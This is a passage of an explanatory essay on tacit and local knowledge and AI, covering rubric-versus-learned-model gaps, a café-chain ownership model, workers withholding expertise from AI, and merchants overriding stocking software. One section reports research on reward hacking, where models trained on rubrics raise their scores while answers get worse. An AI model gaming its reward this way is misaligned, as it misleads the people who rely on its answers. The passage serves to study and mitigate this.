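These gaps would mean little if the rubrics had left out good criteria, so the researchers drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used several automated methods to find more. One method shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks what distinguishes the successful ones. It then shows the model texts whose outcomes the current criteria predicted wrongly and asks again, much as McDermott showed DEC's engineers R1's mistakes. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and it was levelling off at about 0.668.

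To estimate what they had still not found, they borrowed a method called capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist who keeps netting fish that already carry a tag can infer that few untagged fish remain. Here the catch is a round of proposed criteria. Write μ for the share of the latest round's proposals that nobody had made before, and G for the AUC that the search has added so far. Then

value still missing ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

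For story upvotes, G was 0.015 and μ was 0.367, so the bound is about 0.009. Adding that to the articulated model's figure gives 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked this by cutting searches short and comparing the bound with the gains from later rounds. They report in the main text that the bound held at all 30 cut-off points, but the detailed count in their appendix is 18 of 30, with most of the failures in early rounds.

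Adding criteria found by other published methods, and allowing for the bound, reduced the average unarticulated share from 38 percent to 21 percent on the thirteen tasks where the comparison was possible. So nearly half of the apparent gap may have been things that people could state but the original search missed. No expert in any of the fields wrote a rubric for the study, and a rubric from a good editor might shrink the gap further.

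Better scoring of the existing criteria seems to matter less. The researchers estimate that an ideal judge model would raise the articulated AUC by at most 0.031. Rewriting the prompts for each judge raised it by at most 0.05, and only in peer review was the gain that large.

### Removing false clues

The full model may also do better because it uses features that predict a judgment but have nothing to do with quality. For example, a pull request marked "do not merge" in its title seldom gets merged, and a model can learn this without learning anything about code.

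Spangher and colleagues used several tests to find such features. They scrambled the words of each text, since a criterion that is supposed to measure the quality of an argument should stop working when no argument is left. They compared texts of similar length, date or source to see whether a feature still predicted anything. They also used a language model to classify each suspect feature as concerning either the quality of the work or only how it was posted or collected. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55 percent of the popular jokes and 15 percent of the others, and the procedure detected the mark. They corrected for each feature they found by deleting it from the texts, comparing only texts that shared it, or subtracting its influence from the models' scores.

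After the strictest subtraction, only 3 of 13 full models still beat the articulated model. The researchers consider this test too harsh because longer stories may be better, in which case subtracting the effect of length removes some real quality. Their objection is fair, but the size of most gaps remains uncertain. The gaps for story upvotes and citations are more certain, since the full models still scored 0.737 and 0.773 after the subtraction. For whether conference papers were accepted, the full model's score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, below the articulated model's 0.668.

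Even the story result partly reflects timing. When a story was posted and how early it appeared in its thread predict upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the text. Comparing only stories posted at similar points in a thread shrinks the gap by about 30 percent.

### Where the gaps are large

The researchers report that written criteria capture at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks can fall well outside these ranges. The criteria miss as much as 26 percent in mathematics and 28 percent in software, two fields that AI developers often treat as having answers a machine can check. The 28 percent figure is for merged pull requests and comes from a provisional model. On Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions,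 the criteria miss between 8 and 12 percent.

Checks of correctness poorly predicted which mathematical answer a questioner would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Criteria about clarity and brevity predicted this better. A proof checker can establish that two proofs are both correct, but the questioner may understand only one of them.

The articulated model captured about 85 percent of the predictable preference for jokes, using criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal, while programs alone captured far less. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

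Two people read texts that the full model had rated well and the criteria had rated badly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but had trouble saying more exactly what made a text clear or new. Novelty is also hard to judge from one text at a time. When the researchers added a criterion for jokes that regular readers would find cheap or overused, the judge model applied it to 99 percent of the jokes. For citations, they gave the articulated model data on how well the most similar papers had done, as a crude memory of the field. This closed 46 percent of the gap without adding any criteria, but did little or nothing for most other tasks.

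In another experiment, a language model summarised each story in 60 words without seeing the upvotes or the criteria. A model trained on the full stories had outperformed the criteria, and a new model trained on the summaries and upvotes achieved 77 percent of that advantage. This suggests that words can convey most of what matters about a particular story. The part that is hard to articulate seems to be a general account of which stories people like, which the criteria lacked and the new model had to learn from examples.

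### More judges, larger gaps

Across the 28 tasks, written criteria tend to miss more of what is predictable about a judgment when more people are involved in it (rank correlation 0.46). Crowd votes are the hardest to put into words, and the choices of editors and juries are the easiest. In academia, written criteria capture 64 percent of what is predictable about prizes, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. Spangher and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with Collins's idea that some tacit knowledge belongs to a group.

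The correlation could have other explanations. A prize jury is smaller than a crowd, but its members may also have to defend their choice, and so may prefer work whose merits they can name. The researchers accept that the number of judges largely depends on the type of judgment.

A crowd may also contain several groups with different standards, each of which someone could state. The researchers saw this among volunteer moderators, who remove posts that break a community's norms. When they fitted one articulated model to four Reddit communities together, it scored 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When they fitted the same criteria to the books community alone, the articulated model scored 0.837. Most of the gap came from treating communities that weigh the criteria differently as one. Splitting eight other tasks by subfield did not shrink their gaps, so this explanation does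 not cover every case.

### Unwritten but learnable

A machine learned everything in the articulability gap from examples, as it did the support agents' skill. A large gap is therefore a reason to train a system on past decisions instead of giving it a list of instructions, but it does not by itself justify keeping the decision with a person.

Each model chose from several stories written for the same prompt. The articulated model chose one that readers had upvoted in 67 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for the full model and 54 percent for random choice.

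A language model sometimes has relevant knowledge that the rubric fails to draw out. When the researchers asked their judge model directly whether a paper would be highly cited, it scored 0.835, much better than the articulated model's 0.724. The judge may have memorized some famous papers during training. For stories, the direct question did worse than the criteria.

Models that learn from examples can predict less well when standards change. A full model trained on press releases up to 2021 was worse at predicting which ones journalists picked up in 2022 and 2023 than both a model trained on all years and the articulated model. The same happened to a lesser degree with jokes, but hardly at all with paper acceptance or the BBC's most-read articles. The written criteria held up better, although the researchers had found them using texts from all years, which gave the criteria an advantage.

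The gap also excludes any expert judgment that neither model captured. Half of a conference paper's reviewers, chosen at random, predict its acceptance with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. The reviewers do better partly because their reviews influence the decision. The rest of the difference may come from expertise that the full model lacks, which the study does not measure.

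### What written criteria do to a trained model

Developers use all three kinds of signal to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and is adjusted to score higher. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests; from a language model that applies a rubric or a set of written principles, sometimes called a constitution; or from a reward model trained on people's choices. If the score leaves out something people care about, training does not protect it and may make it worse when doing so raises the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

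Spangher and colleagues report that choosing texts by articulated criteria loses some of the unarticulated preference. They had language models write stories, jokes and mathematics answers, added some written by humans, and ranked them with both the articulated and full models. For one prompt about a necromancer, the articulated model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, while the full model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top choice about tenth out of 22.

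On average, the text the full model scored highest ranked above 71 percent of the pool under the articulated model, and the text the articulated model scored highest ranked above 69 percent under the full model. The difference is small and was reversed for mathematics. The researchers did not ask people which texts they preferred or train a model on either score, so this is weak evidence about training.

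Experiments that train models give firmer support. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on rubrics beat its untrained version when judges used the rubric, but lost when they compared answers without it. A stronger judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised long-winded, irrelevant or inaccurate answers, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would have pushed the model toward those faults.

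*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger effect in medical consultations. Training on a rubric raised the model's score for covering the listed items by 5 points but lowered its score for appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. Two language models that judged the answers without seeing the rubric both preferred the model without rubric training, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. Their preferences are not direct evidence of what doctors or patients would prefer.

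*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of a rubric's criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Both methods may reduce gaming, but dropping criteria adds no new ones, and a repair can add only those that a person or model can put into words.

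People can also read the same written principles differently. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied one written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60 percent of the time. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A developer who trains a model on principles likewise depends on how the judge model interprets them, and may need examples of decisions that people consider right.

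### When to leave the judgment to people

The researchers recommend measuring the articulability gap before choosing a method. If it is small, instructions and rubrics will probably be enough. If it is large, developers should be more careful about training on stated criteria. Where no learning method recovers the knowledge, they suggest leaving the judgment to people or accepting that AI may never do it well, and they call this last suggestion speculative. The size of the gap does not settle when a system should defer, because the gap measures knowledge that the full model has already learned.

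One of their examples, taken from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, is a genuine love letter. Its value depends on who wrote it and what the writer and recipient share. A model might write a letter that readers rate more highly, but the recipient could still have good reason to want one written by the person who signed it.

Spangher and colleagues tested other explanations for the gaps, and most failed, so they interpret the gaps as tacit knowledge of the kind a person holds. They do not claim to have shown this, and an explanation they did not test could still be right.

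Their tasks also concern judgments of texts, so the model could usually read most of what mattered, whereas local knowledge is often not written down. The study comes closest to local knowledge in a small task about the American television show *Saturday Night Live*, which rehearses more sketches than it broadcasts. The researchers tried to predict from transcripts which sketches the producers would cut after the dress rehearsal, and their models did no better than chance. With only 72 sketches, they could have missed a weak signal. But the producers had seen how well each sketch played in rehearsal, which a transcript does not record.

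## Moving a café manager's knowledge to headquarters

The manager of one café in a chain may know things that the till doesn't record, such as that the office next door closes on Fridays or that the regulars dislike the new cake. Headquarters usually doesn't know these things, so it has good reason to let the manager decide what to bake. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that this reason is weakening, because headquarters can increasingly use AI to capture what managers know. They present their argument as a reply to Hayek and develop it in an economic model, with a café chain as one example.

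### Who should own the cafés

The model has two local managers and a headquarters. Each café, with its ovens, is an asset that either its manager or headquarters can own. The three parties first agree on who owns what. Each then chooses how much to invest in things that a contract can't specify in advance, such as learning the neighbourhood's tastes. Finally, they divide the earnings.

They divide it by the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing a group's earnings. Imagine the three parties joining the business in random order, with each receiving whatever their arrival adds. A party's share is its average over all six possible orders. The managers can't do business with each other unless headquarters takes part. In half of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and so adds only what they could earn alone. In one order out of six, the manager finds only headquarters there, and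 in one out of three, the manager joins last. The manager's reward for a little extra effort is therefore

⅓ × (its value when all three work together) + ⅙ × (its value with headquarters only) + ½ × (its value to the manager alone)

If headquarters owns the café, the manager has nothing to work with outside the chain, so the last term is zero. If the manager owns it, that term rewards the manager's effort even if the manager and the chain later fall out.

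The rest depends on two multipliers. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times more valuable an investment becomes when headquarters directs both cafés instead of one. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of an investment's value that a manager who owns the café could still get without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

Write v for what the extra effort is worth when the manager and headquarters work together with that one café. The one-third term is the same whoever owns the cafés, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains of the manager's reward is

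λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés

v/6 + αv/2 if each manager owns one

Central ownership gives the manager the larger reward when λ > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. If v is also 60, a manager who owns the café gets 10 + 6 = 16. Under central ownership, the manager gets 16 if λ is 1.6 and 20 if λ is 2. The threshold is 1 for a manager who could achieve nothing alone (α = 0), so any gain from coordination makes central ownership better for that manager. It rises to 4 for a manager who needs no help (α = 1).

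Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Above the threshold, everyone invests more under central ownership, and the chain earns more. Below it, the managers invest less under central ownership while headquarters invests more, so the chain could earn more under either arrangement. A coordination gain of 1.5 would not by itself show that the managers should own their cafés.

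### When the knowledge cannot move

To represent Hayek's argument, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, local knowledge, and assume that a café is worthless to anyone who lacks the knowledge that goes with it. Suppose managers can't transfer this knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with one manager it can use only the café that manager knows. Their bargain then includes no gain from coordination, and the manager's reward falls to v/6. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés. The managers should therefore own them, however large λ is.

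If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own each café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the threshold of 1 + 3α applies again. The table shows the manager's reward for effort worth 60 when α is 0.2. It excludes the part of the reward that is the same under either owner.

| | Headquarters owns the cafés | Managers own the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cannot move | 10 | 16 |
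| Knowledge can move, λ = 1.5 | 15 | 16 |
| Knowledge can move, λ = 2 | 20 | 16 |

Making the manager's knowledge transferable removes Hayek's objection to letting headquarters decide. Whether headquarters should decide then depends on how much there is to gain from coordination.

Headquarters also has to cope with all the information it receives. In a larger version of the model, there are N similar managers, and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. Central ownership is then sure to do better if

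λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 2.4 if headquarters can handle 50 cafés and about 1.2 if it can handle all 100. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, the number headquarters can handle, because models can take in much longer inputs than before, look up facts in very large collections and work faster.

The model leaves out much of what makes local knowledge difficult. In the model, knowledge either stays with the manager or moves as a whole. The copy is as good as the original and, unlike the knowledge of Hayek's shipper, never goes out of date. The model also concerns ownership and effort, so it can't be used to work out how much worse a cake order becomes when whoever places it doesn't know about the office next door. In the notation of the first section, the manager's private information U is either indispensable or already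 part of the shared data X, but most real cases lie in between.

### How AI is supposed to move it

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways AI makes more knowledge transferable. It makes existing records easier to use, for example by turning scanned archives into searchable text. It also extracts tacit skills from recordings of people at work, as in the support-agent study, which Brynjolfsson co-wrote. Finally, it finds patterns that no person could list, such as signs of fraud across millions of payments.

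Searchable records contain a café manager's knowledge only if somebody wrote it down. Learning from recordings requires the manager to work where a machine can observe them. Headquarters can find sales patterns across the chain without the manager's help, and these patterns might make some of the manager's knowledge unnecessary.

A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive that a lorry had room to spare, or that a customer always bought peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, using Walmart as their retail example, believe that machine learning on detailed sales data at headquarters can now reverse that advantage. This is convincing for the ice cream, because a loyal customer leaves a record with every purchase, but less convincing for the lorry, because sales data don't show its spare room. Headquarters would need to track the load before the lorry left.

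Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept some limits. People still read faces and voices better than AI in many settings, and models trained on past data can fail in rare situations. Local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent times, when reacting quickly to local information is especially valuable. Laws may require a person to decide, and customers may prefer one. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

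### Cookies, shops and concentration

If the argument is right, firms should become larger, industries should become more concentrated, and local managers should have less freedom. Some of the evidence is older than modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built an expert system that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. The chain's co-founder, Debbi Fields, said that "the manager’s responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan".

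Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. By 1991, a system generated each shop's orders automatically, and central category managers decided what each shop would stock.

Both cases show that a chain can take decisions away from its shops, but not that the new decisions were better than a good manager's, or that anyone first had to capture the managers' tacit knowledge. The cookie chain may have found that a traffic forecast was good enough. Neither company needed AI that could learn tacit skills, so cheaper data alone might produce the same result.

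The rest of the evidence is about market structure. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to more than 40 percent today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology also tend to grow larger. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect these trends, but a chain's size does not show how much its local managers are free to decide. They leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI take decisions away from local managers.

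They also warn that centralisation may give people less reason to invest in their own skills. In their model this danger is greatest when λ is below the threshold but headquarters contributes enough that central ownership is still better for the chain as a whole. The manager then has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood, even though the chain gains.

### The franchisee's side

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment published with the model, Goldfarb points out that a franchise's tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. Staff there know how to market the brand and manage suppliers, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, it may transfer what headquarters knows to independent owners. A restaurant owner with a good AI system could forecast demand, manage stock and analyse customers without joining a chain.

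Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility but argue that headquarters keeps the advantage where cafés gain a lot from coordination. Goldfarb replies in effect that coordination doesn't require common ownership. Amazon's marketplace and Shopify give small sellers tools for payments, logistics and analysis, but the sellers make their own business decisions. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and the internet did, and notes that 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI in late 2024.

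In the model, a manager who can do more alone has a higher α. If AI raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. The same technology can therefore make local knowledge transferable and make the manager less dependent on headquarters, and the model alone isn't enough to determine which effect is larger. The forecasting tool benefits a salaried manager less than a franchisee, because it is of little use to someone who can't take over a café.

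### Knowledge that comes from deciding

Followers of Hayek have a different objection, that local knowledge isn't a stock somebody could collect. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay that names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, argues that much economic knowledge doesn't exist until someone acts. For example, nobody knows whether people will buy an unusual product until an entrepreneur tries selling it, so until then a model has no data from which to learn the answer.

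One of its examples is the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although the company's market research had found no demand for a player that couldn't record. The product helped create that demand. But Morita ran Sony and overruled the rest of the company, so the example supports acting on a hunch more than leaving decisions to the person on the spot.

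The objection, applied to the café, is that a manager who only carries out a plan soon stops learning. If headquarters sets the number of cakes, nobody in the café discovers that twice as many would have sold in the rain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig include the manager's effort to learn local tastes as one of the investments in their model, but they assume that such learning remains useful and possible after headquarters takes control.

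Headquarters could also produce new knowledge by running experiments. A chain with 100 cafés could bake extra cakes in 20 of them on rainy days and compare the results with the other 80, which a single manager can't do. But it would learn only about ideas that somebody thought to test, and many of those come from people who talk to customers. Taking decisions away from managers does the least harm if they can still propose trials and have some reason to do so.

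The essay's second argument is about what gets recorded. A bank manager meeting a business owner who wants more time to repay a loan may sense that the owner is in trouble. A system that learns from such meetings might receive the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake or the pauses, because somebody chose which data to keep. More cameras and microphones would solve part of this problem, as they did for driving, a skill that Polanyi believed no amount of theory could replace. The essay argues that reading people is a different kind of skill, and that more computing power won't help. That is a prediction about AI that better models may prove wrong, whereas the argument about untried decisions doesn't depend on how good the model is.

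### Whether people agree to hand it over

In the model, a manager can't refuse to pass on knowledge once the technology to transfer it exists. In a real company, someone has to explain the exceptions and correct the system's mistakes, and may wonder what will happen to their job afterwards.

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether professionals would share their expertise less willingly with AI than with people. The 61 participants, who worked in management, sales, human resources or marketing, each completed a simulated task from their own field. In the sales task, for instance, a customer wanted a larger discount than the participant was allowed to approve. Participants described what they would do, explained why, and discussed it with two simulated colleagues. A language model then turned this material into a list of reusable knowledge, which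 the participants could correct.

Finally, the participants decided whether their organisation could keep the material for others to use. They had been randomly assigned to hear that the users would be either other professionals or AI systems. Of the 31 asked to share with people, 30 agreed (96.8 percent), compared with 23 of the 30 asked to share with AI (76.7 percent).

The difference is statistically significant, but it rests on seven refusals against one, so its true size is uncertain. Most people were still willing to share with AI. They were taking part in a paid study with an invented employer and might be more guarded about their real work, though a real employer may not give them a choice.

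Participants sharing their knowledge with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, and more control over how others interpreted it, than those sharing with people. Five in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. Half of those sharing with people mentioned the benefit to others, but only about a quarter of the AI group did. Fear of having their knowledge used out of context was about equally common in both groups.

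Among those who agreed to share, nearly nine in ten released their finished work, but about two-thirds released their conversations with colleagues. They worried that conversations contained private remarks or would be misunderstood. The same was true whether a person or an AI system would use the material. This reluctance makes local knowledge harder to capture, because much of it comes up in conversation.

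### Why withholding can be rational

A larger experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, measured what people would give up to keep their data out of AI training. The economists Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li showed half of 971 online workers a video explaining that records of people's work, including their own survey answers, can be used to train AI. The others saw a similar video that left this out. When offered $10 for their past survey data, 41 percent of the informed group refused, compared with 25 percent of the others. The workers were turning down real money, though survey answers are far less valuable than a career's worth of expertise.

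An earlier draft of *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) explains why an employee might withhold knowledge even if they don't dislike AI. In its model, workers bargain over wages in two periods. What they reveal in the first helps the firm build an AI system that can do some of their work in the second, which weakens their bargaining position. A worker who foresees this holds something back, so the firm gets less output in the first period and a worse system in the second. Under some conditions, even the firm ends up worse off than if the AI didn't exist, and it would gain by promising not to train on its workers' data if they believed the promise.

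Joshua Gans and Peter Landry modelled the starker case in which successful training ends the worker's job. *Why training an AI replacement can create a dilemma for workers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes their result. Dismissal is a weak threat against a worker who deliberately slows the training, because the firm needs their help to finish it. The firm may have to pay more or accept slower progress. In the model, a credible bonus on completion solves the problem if it equals how much more the job was worth to the worker than their next best alternative.

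Workplace reports from 2026 fit these models, though the reports are weaker evidence. Fast Company's *More than a third of workers say they're hoarding expertise* attributes the hoarding to workers' fear that the AI agents they are being asked to train will replace them. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reports that workers are keeping their expertise from colleagues too. If so, the hoarding also affects new café managers, who learn much of the job from experienced ones. Trattner (2026), in *The question behind AI panic*, writes that workers may also hide how much faster AI has made them if speed makes them look replaceable.

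### Recording people instead of asking them

An employer can try to get around this by recording the work. In the early twentieth century, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks onto factory floors to write down what workers knew, according to the Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026). In spring 2026, Meta told thousands of American employees that software on their computers would capture their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, Fast Company reports.

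Recording can capture skills that people can't describe, and it leaves them fewer ways to withhold what they know. But it captures only what happens on the device. A log of the café manager's orders would include a smaller cake order on Friday but not the closed office that explains it. People who know they are being recorded can also change what they do. Workers in Cullen and colleagues' research believed that they had a lot of control over what their employer could see, for instance by discussing things outside the monitored channels. The records might then look complete but lack the most useful knowledge.

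Participants in Song and colleagues' experiment who were asked to share with AI particularly valued being able to correct, restrict or withdraw their contributions, but that control may be hard to provide. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a support worker who replaces an AI's reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The correction is logged, a quality team turns it into a model answer, and engineers use that answer to adjust a model, which carries the result into a later assistant. The company can delete the log entry if it knows who wrote it. Once the correction has changed the model's weights, however, there is no separate item to delete, and methods for removing its influence are hard to verify.

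When the worker leaves, the company keeps the system their judgment shaped, while the worker loses access to the prompts and examples they built up. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed what from the start and agreeing on a procedure for departures. The company's advantage may not last when the knowledge is local, because a chain that replaces its café manager keeps a good record of last year's neighbourhood but has nobody to notice when the neighbourhood changes.

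### Paying for knowledge

In Cullen and colleagues' survey, 70 percent of the workers who had learned about AI training wanted the right to sell their own work data. In the model, this right removes their reason to withhold it, but can leave them worse off than if the AI didn't exist. Suppose two managers have the same skill with difficult customers. Once headquarters has bought one manager's data, it doesn't need the other's, so it can make them compete to sell and pay very little. If the managers own the data together and bargain as a group, headquarters can't do this, and both sides gain from the AI.

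This problem is serious for general skills that many employees share, because one person's knowledge can replace another's. It is less serious for knowledge of one particular street, which data from a café across town won't replace, so the person who has it is in a stronger position to bargain alone. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy initiative at Brookings, has proposed laws against "expertise theft" that would support workers' ownership of their capabilities. Such laws would have to settle whether the owner is the individual or the group.

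Money may not be the only way to get employees to share what they know. Participants in Song and colleagues' study cared more about getting credit for reuse of their knowledge when they shared it with AI than when they shared it with people, although some wanted to stay anonymous. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial of credit at a large consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees to build AI agents from their own knowledge. Half of the teams, chosen at random, can earn recognition, better chances of promotion and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave. The trial has no results yet. Its main measure is how many people sign up, but the economists also plan to examine the training and data that employees supply, since someone can sign up and still leave out important knowledge.

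## Shop managers who override stocking software

A company that can't get its staff's knowledge into its software can let the staff overrule the software instead. The staff then don't have to write down what they know, but they will also act on mistaken hunches. Retailers are well placed to find out whether overrides help overall, because they make the same kind of decision thousands of times and can measure the profit.

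### A year of ignored vetoes

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) analysed an experiment at an American retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why stocking such shops is hard. A car model has about 30,000 parts, most of which fit no other model, and stock turns over only about once a year. But customers with a broken-down car won't wait for an order, so the shop loses the sale if it doesn't have the part.

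The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. It then flagged underperforming parts for removal. Merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, could overrule the software, and they kept the flagged parts more than half the time.

To test whether the merchants' vetoes reflected knowledge or just stubbornness, the retailer ignored them in some stores for 12 months. For each part separately, it followed the software in about 15 percent of stores, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest. This compares the same part in similar stores, so the result can't be due to merchants stepping in mainly on difficult parts.

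Profit on a part was the margin on units sold minus the cost of holding the part in stock, which the retailer put at 25 percent of the part's cost a year. The main analysis also counted the value of leftover stock. Holding costs matter a lot for slow sellers. If a part costs 40 and sells for 60, keeping one on the shelf for a year costs 10 and selling it earns 20. Leaving aside leftover value, the part is worth keeping only if it has at least an even chance of selling that year.

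The merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it by more than 23 percent on growth-stage parts, which are new to the market. The overrides lost money overall because the vast majority of parts were mature or declining, and the software did better on those. The gain on new parts is the firmer finding because it remained significant at the 1 percent level under every alternative assumption tried, while the overall loss was often significant only at the 10 percent level.

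### What the merchants had heard

While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. An auto parts retailer therefore has few sales of a new part to learn from, but the manufacturer can already see which parts are failing. Merchants told Kesavan and Kushwaha in interviews that they talk to suppliers about this all the time.

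This knowledge is private information, but it isn't especially tacit, since a supplier can share it in casual conversation. It also isn't specific to any one shop, and the "man on the spot" who has it is someone at head office with the right contacts.

The interviews make this explanation plausible, but the experiment did not vary what suppliers told merchants. The software may simply have been poor at forecasting demand for new parts, in which case anyone with a general sense of the car market might have improved on it.

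### Why a tip is worth more when data are thin

A made-up example shows why the same tip can be valuable for a new part and nearly worthless for an old one. Suppose the software's uncertainty about a new part's average monthly sales, measured as a variance, is 100. Each month of sales gives it a reading of that average with an error variance of 100. After *n* months, the remaining variance is

v = 100 / (1 + n)

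A supplier's tip, with an independent error variance of 100, reduces this by v² / (v + 100).

| Months of sales data | Variance without the tip | Variance with the tip | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 24 | 4 | 3.85 | 0.15 |

The tip is equally accurate in every row, but after two years the sales record already contains almost all the information the tip could add. If the merchant gives the tip as much weight as before, the forecast will get worse.

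The calculation applies to lasting facts that sales eventually reveal. A manager's warning about Saturday's street fair stays valuable however much sales data accumulates, because past sales can't give the date of an unscheduled fair. Data can therefore be insufficient even for an old product when something unusual is about to happen.

Thin data also aren't enough to make an override worthwhile. Local knowledge is worth most where data are thin, but the merchant has to have some. Parts in these shops sell so slowly that even an old part has little sales history in any one store, yet merchants did worse than the software on old parts. The software could draw on other data, such as car registrations, and the merchants apparently had no equally good source.

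### A rule for when to allow overrides

The obvious rule is to let merchants veto the removal of growth-stage parts and follow the software on the rest. The retailer would need to define "growth stage" by something merchants can't stretch, such as the number of months since the first sale. It could still accept a veto on an old part for a specific reason that someone can check, such as a safety recall that will send thousands of owners looking for the part. It should also keep ignoring vetoes in a few randomly chosen stores so that it can tell if the merchants or the software improve.

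Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest dividing the work differently, with merchants choosing the products and the software assigning them to stores. Merchants would use what they hear from suppliers without having to make thousands of decisions about individual stores.

A retailer might also give some managers more freedom than others. In *Decentralized Decision-Making in Retail Chains*, Aguirregabiria and Guiton (2023) found large differences among the inventory decisions of 634 store managers in one chain, so a rule that suits the average manager may work badly for many of them.

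### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment at a spare-parts chain that let merchants adjust the demand forecast but left the stocking decision to an algorithm. This raised profit by 4.92 percent compared with full automation.

They also worked out when an adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the algorithm's error and η the merchant's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

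var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Every adjustment adds some noise, var(η). Adjustments reduce the variance of the error only if merchants tend to move the forecast down when it is too high and up when it is too low, strongly enough that cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). Even merchants with real private information can fail to meet this condition. For these merchants, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so their adjustments reduced the variance of the error by about 1,768.

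The improvement was again concentrated in new products. Merchants' adjustments reduced Kesavan and colleagues' measure of squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35 for growth products. For established products, the error stayed almost unchanged at about 2.25, even though merchants had changed the forecasts for about 80 percent of them.

Merchants' adjustments also raised profit on established products that earned a lot, so a rule that allowed adjustments only for new products would still have cost this chain money. The 20 percent of products with the highest gross margins accounted for 97 percent of the total gain, while adjustments to some low-earning products reduced profit. Merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake. A better rule would consider a product's earnings as well as its age.

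The two experiments involved different decisions, so the change from a loss of 5.77 percent to a gain of 4.92 percent doesn't prove that adjusting forecasts is better than vetoing decisions. It may still be better, because it leaves the algorithm to calculate whether the expected sales will cover the cost of holding a part. A merchant who hears that a part will sell well knows something about demand but may misjudge whether stocking it is worth the cost.

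### Grocery orders and busy days

Managers also override software for reasons unrelated to demand. Staff have to unpack a Saturday delivery while the shop is full of customers, so a manager who moves the order to Wednesday gets an easier weekend, whether or not the chain benefits.

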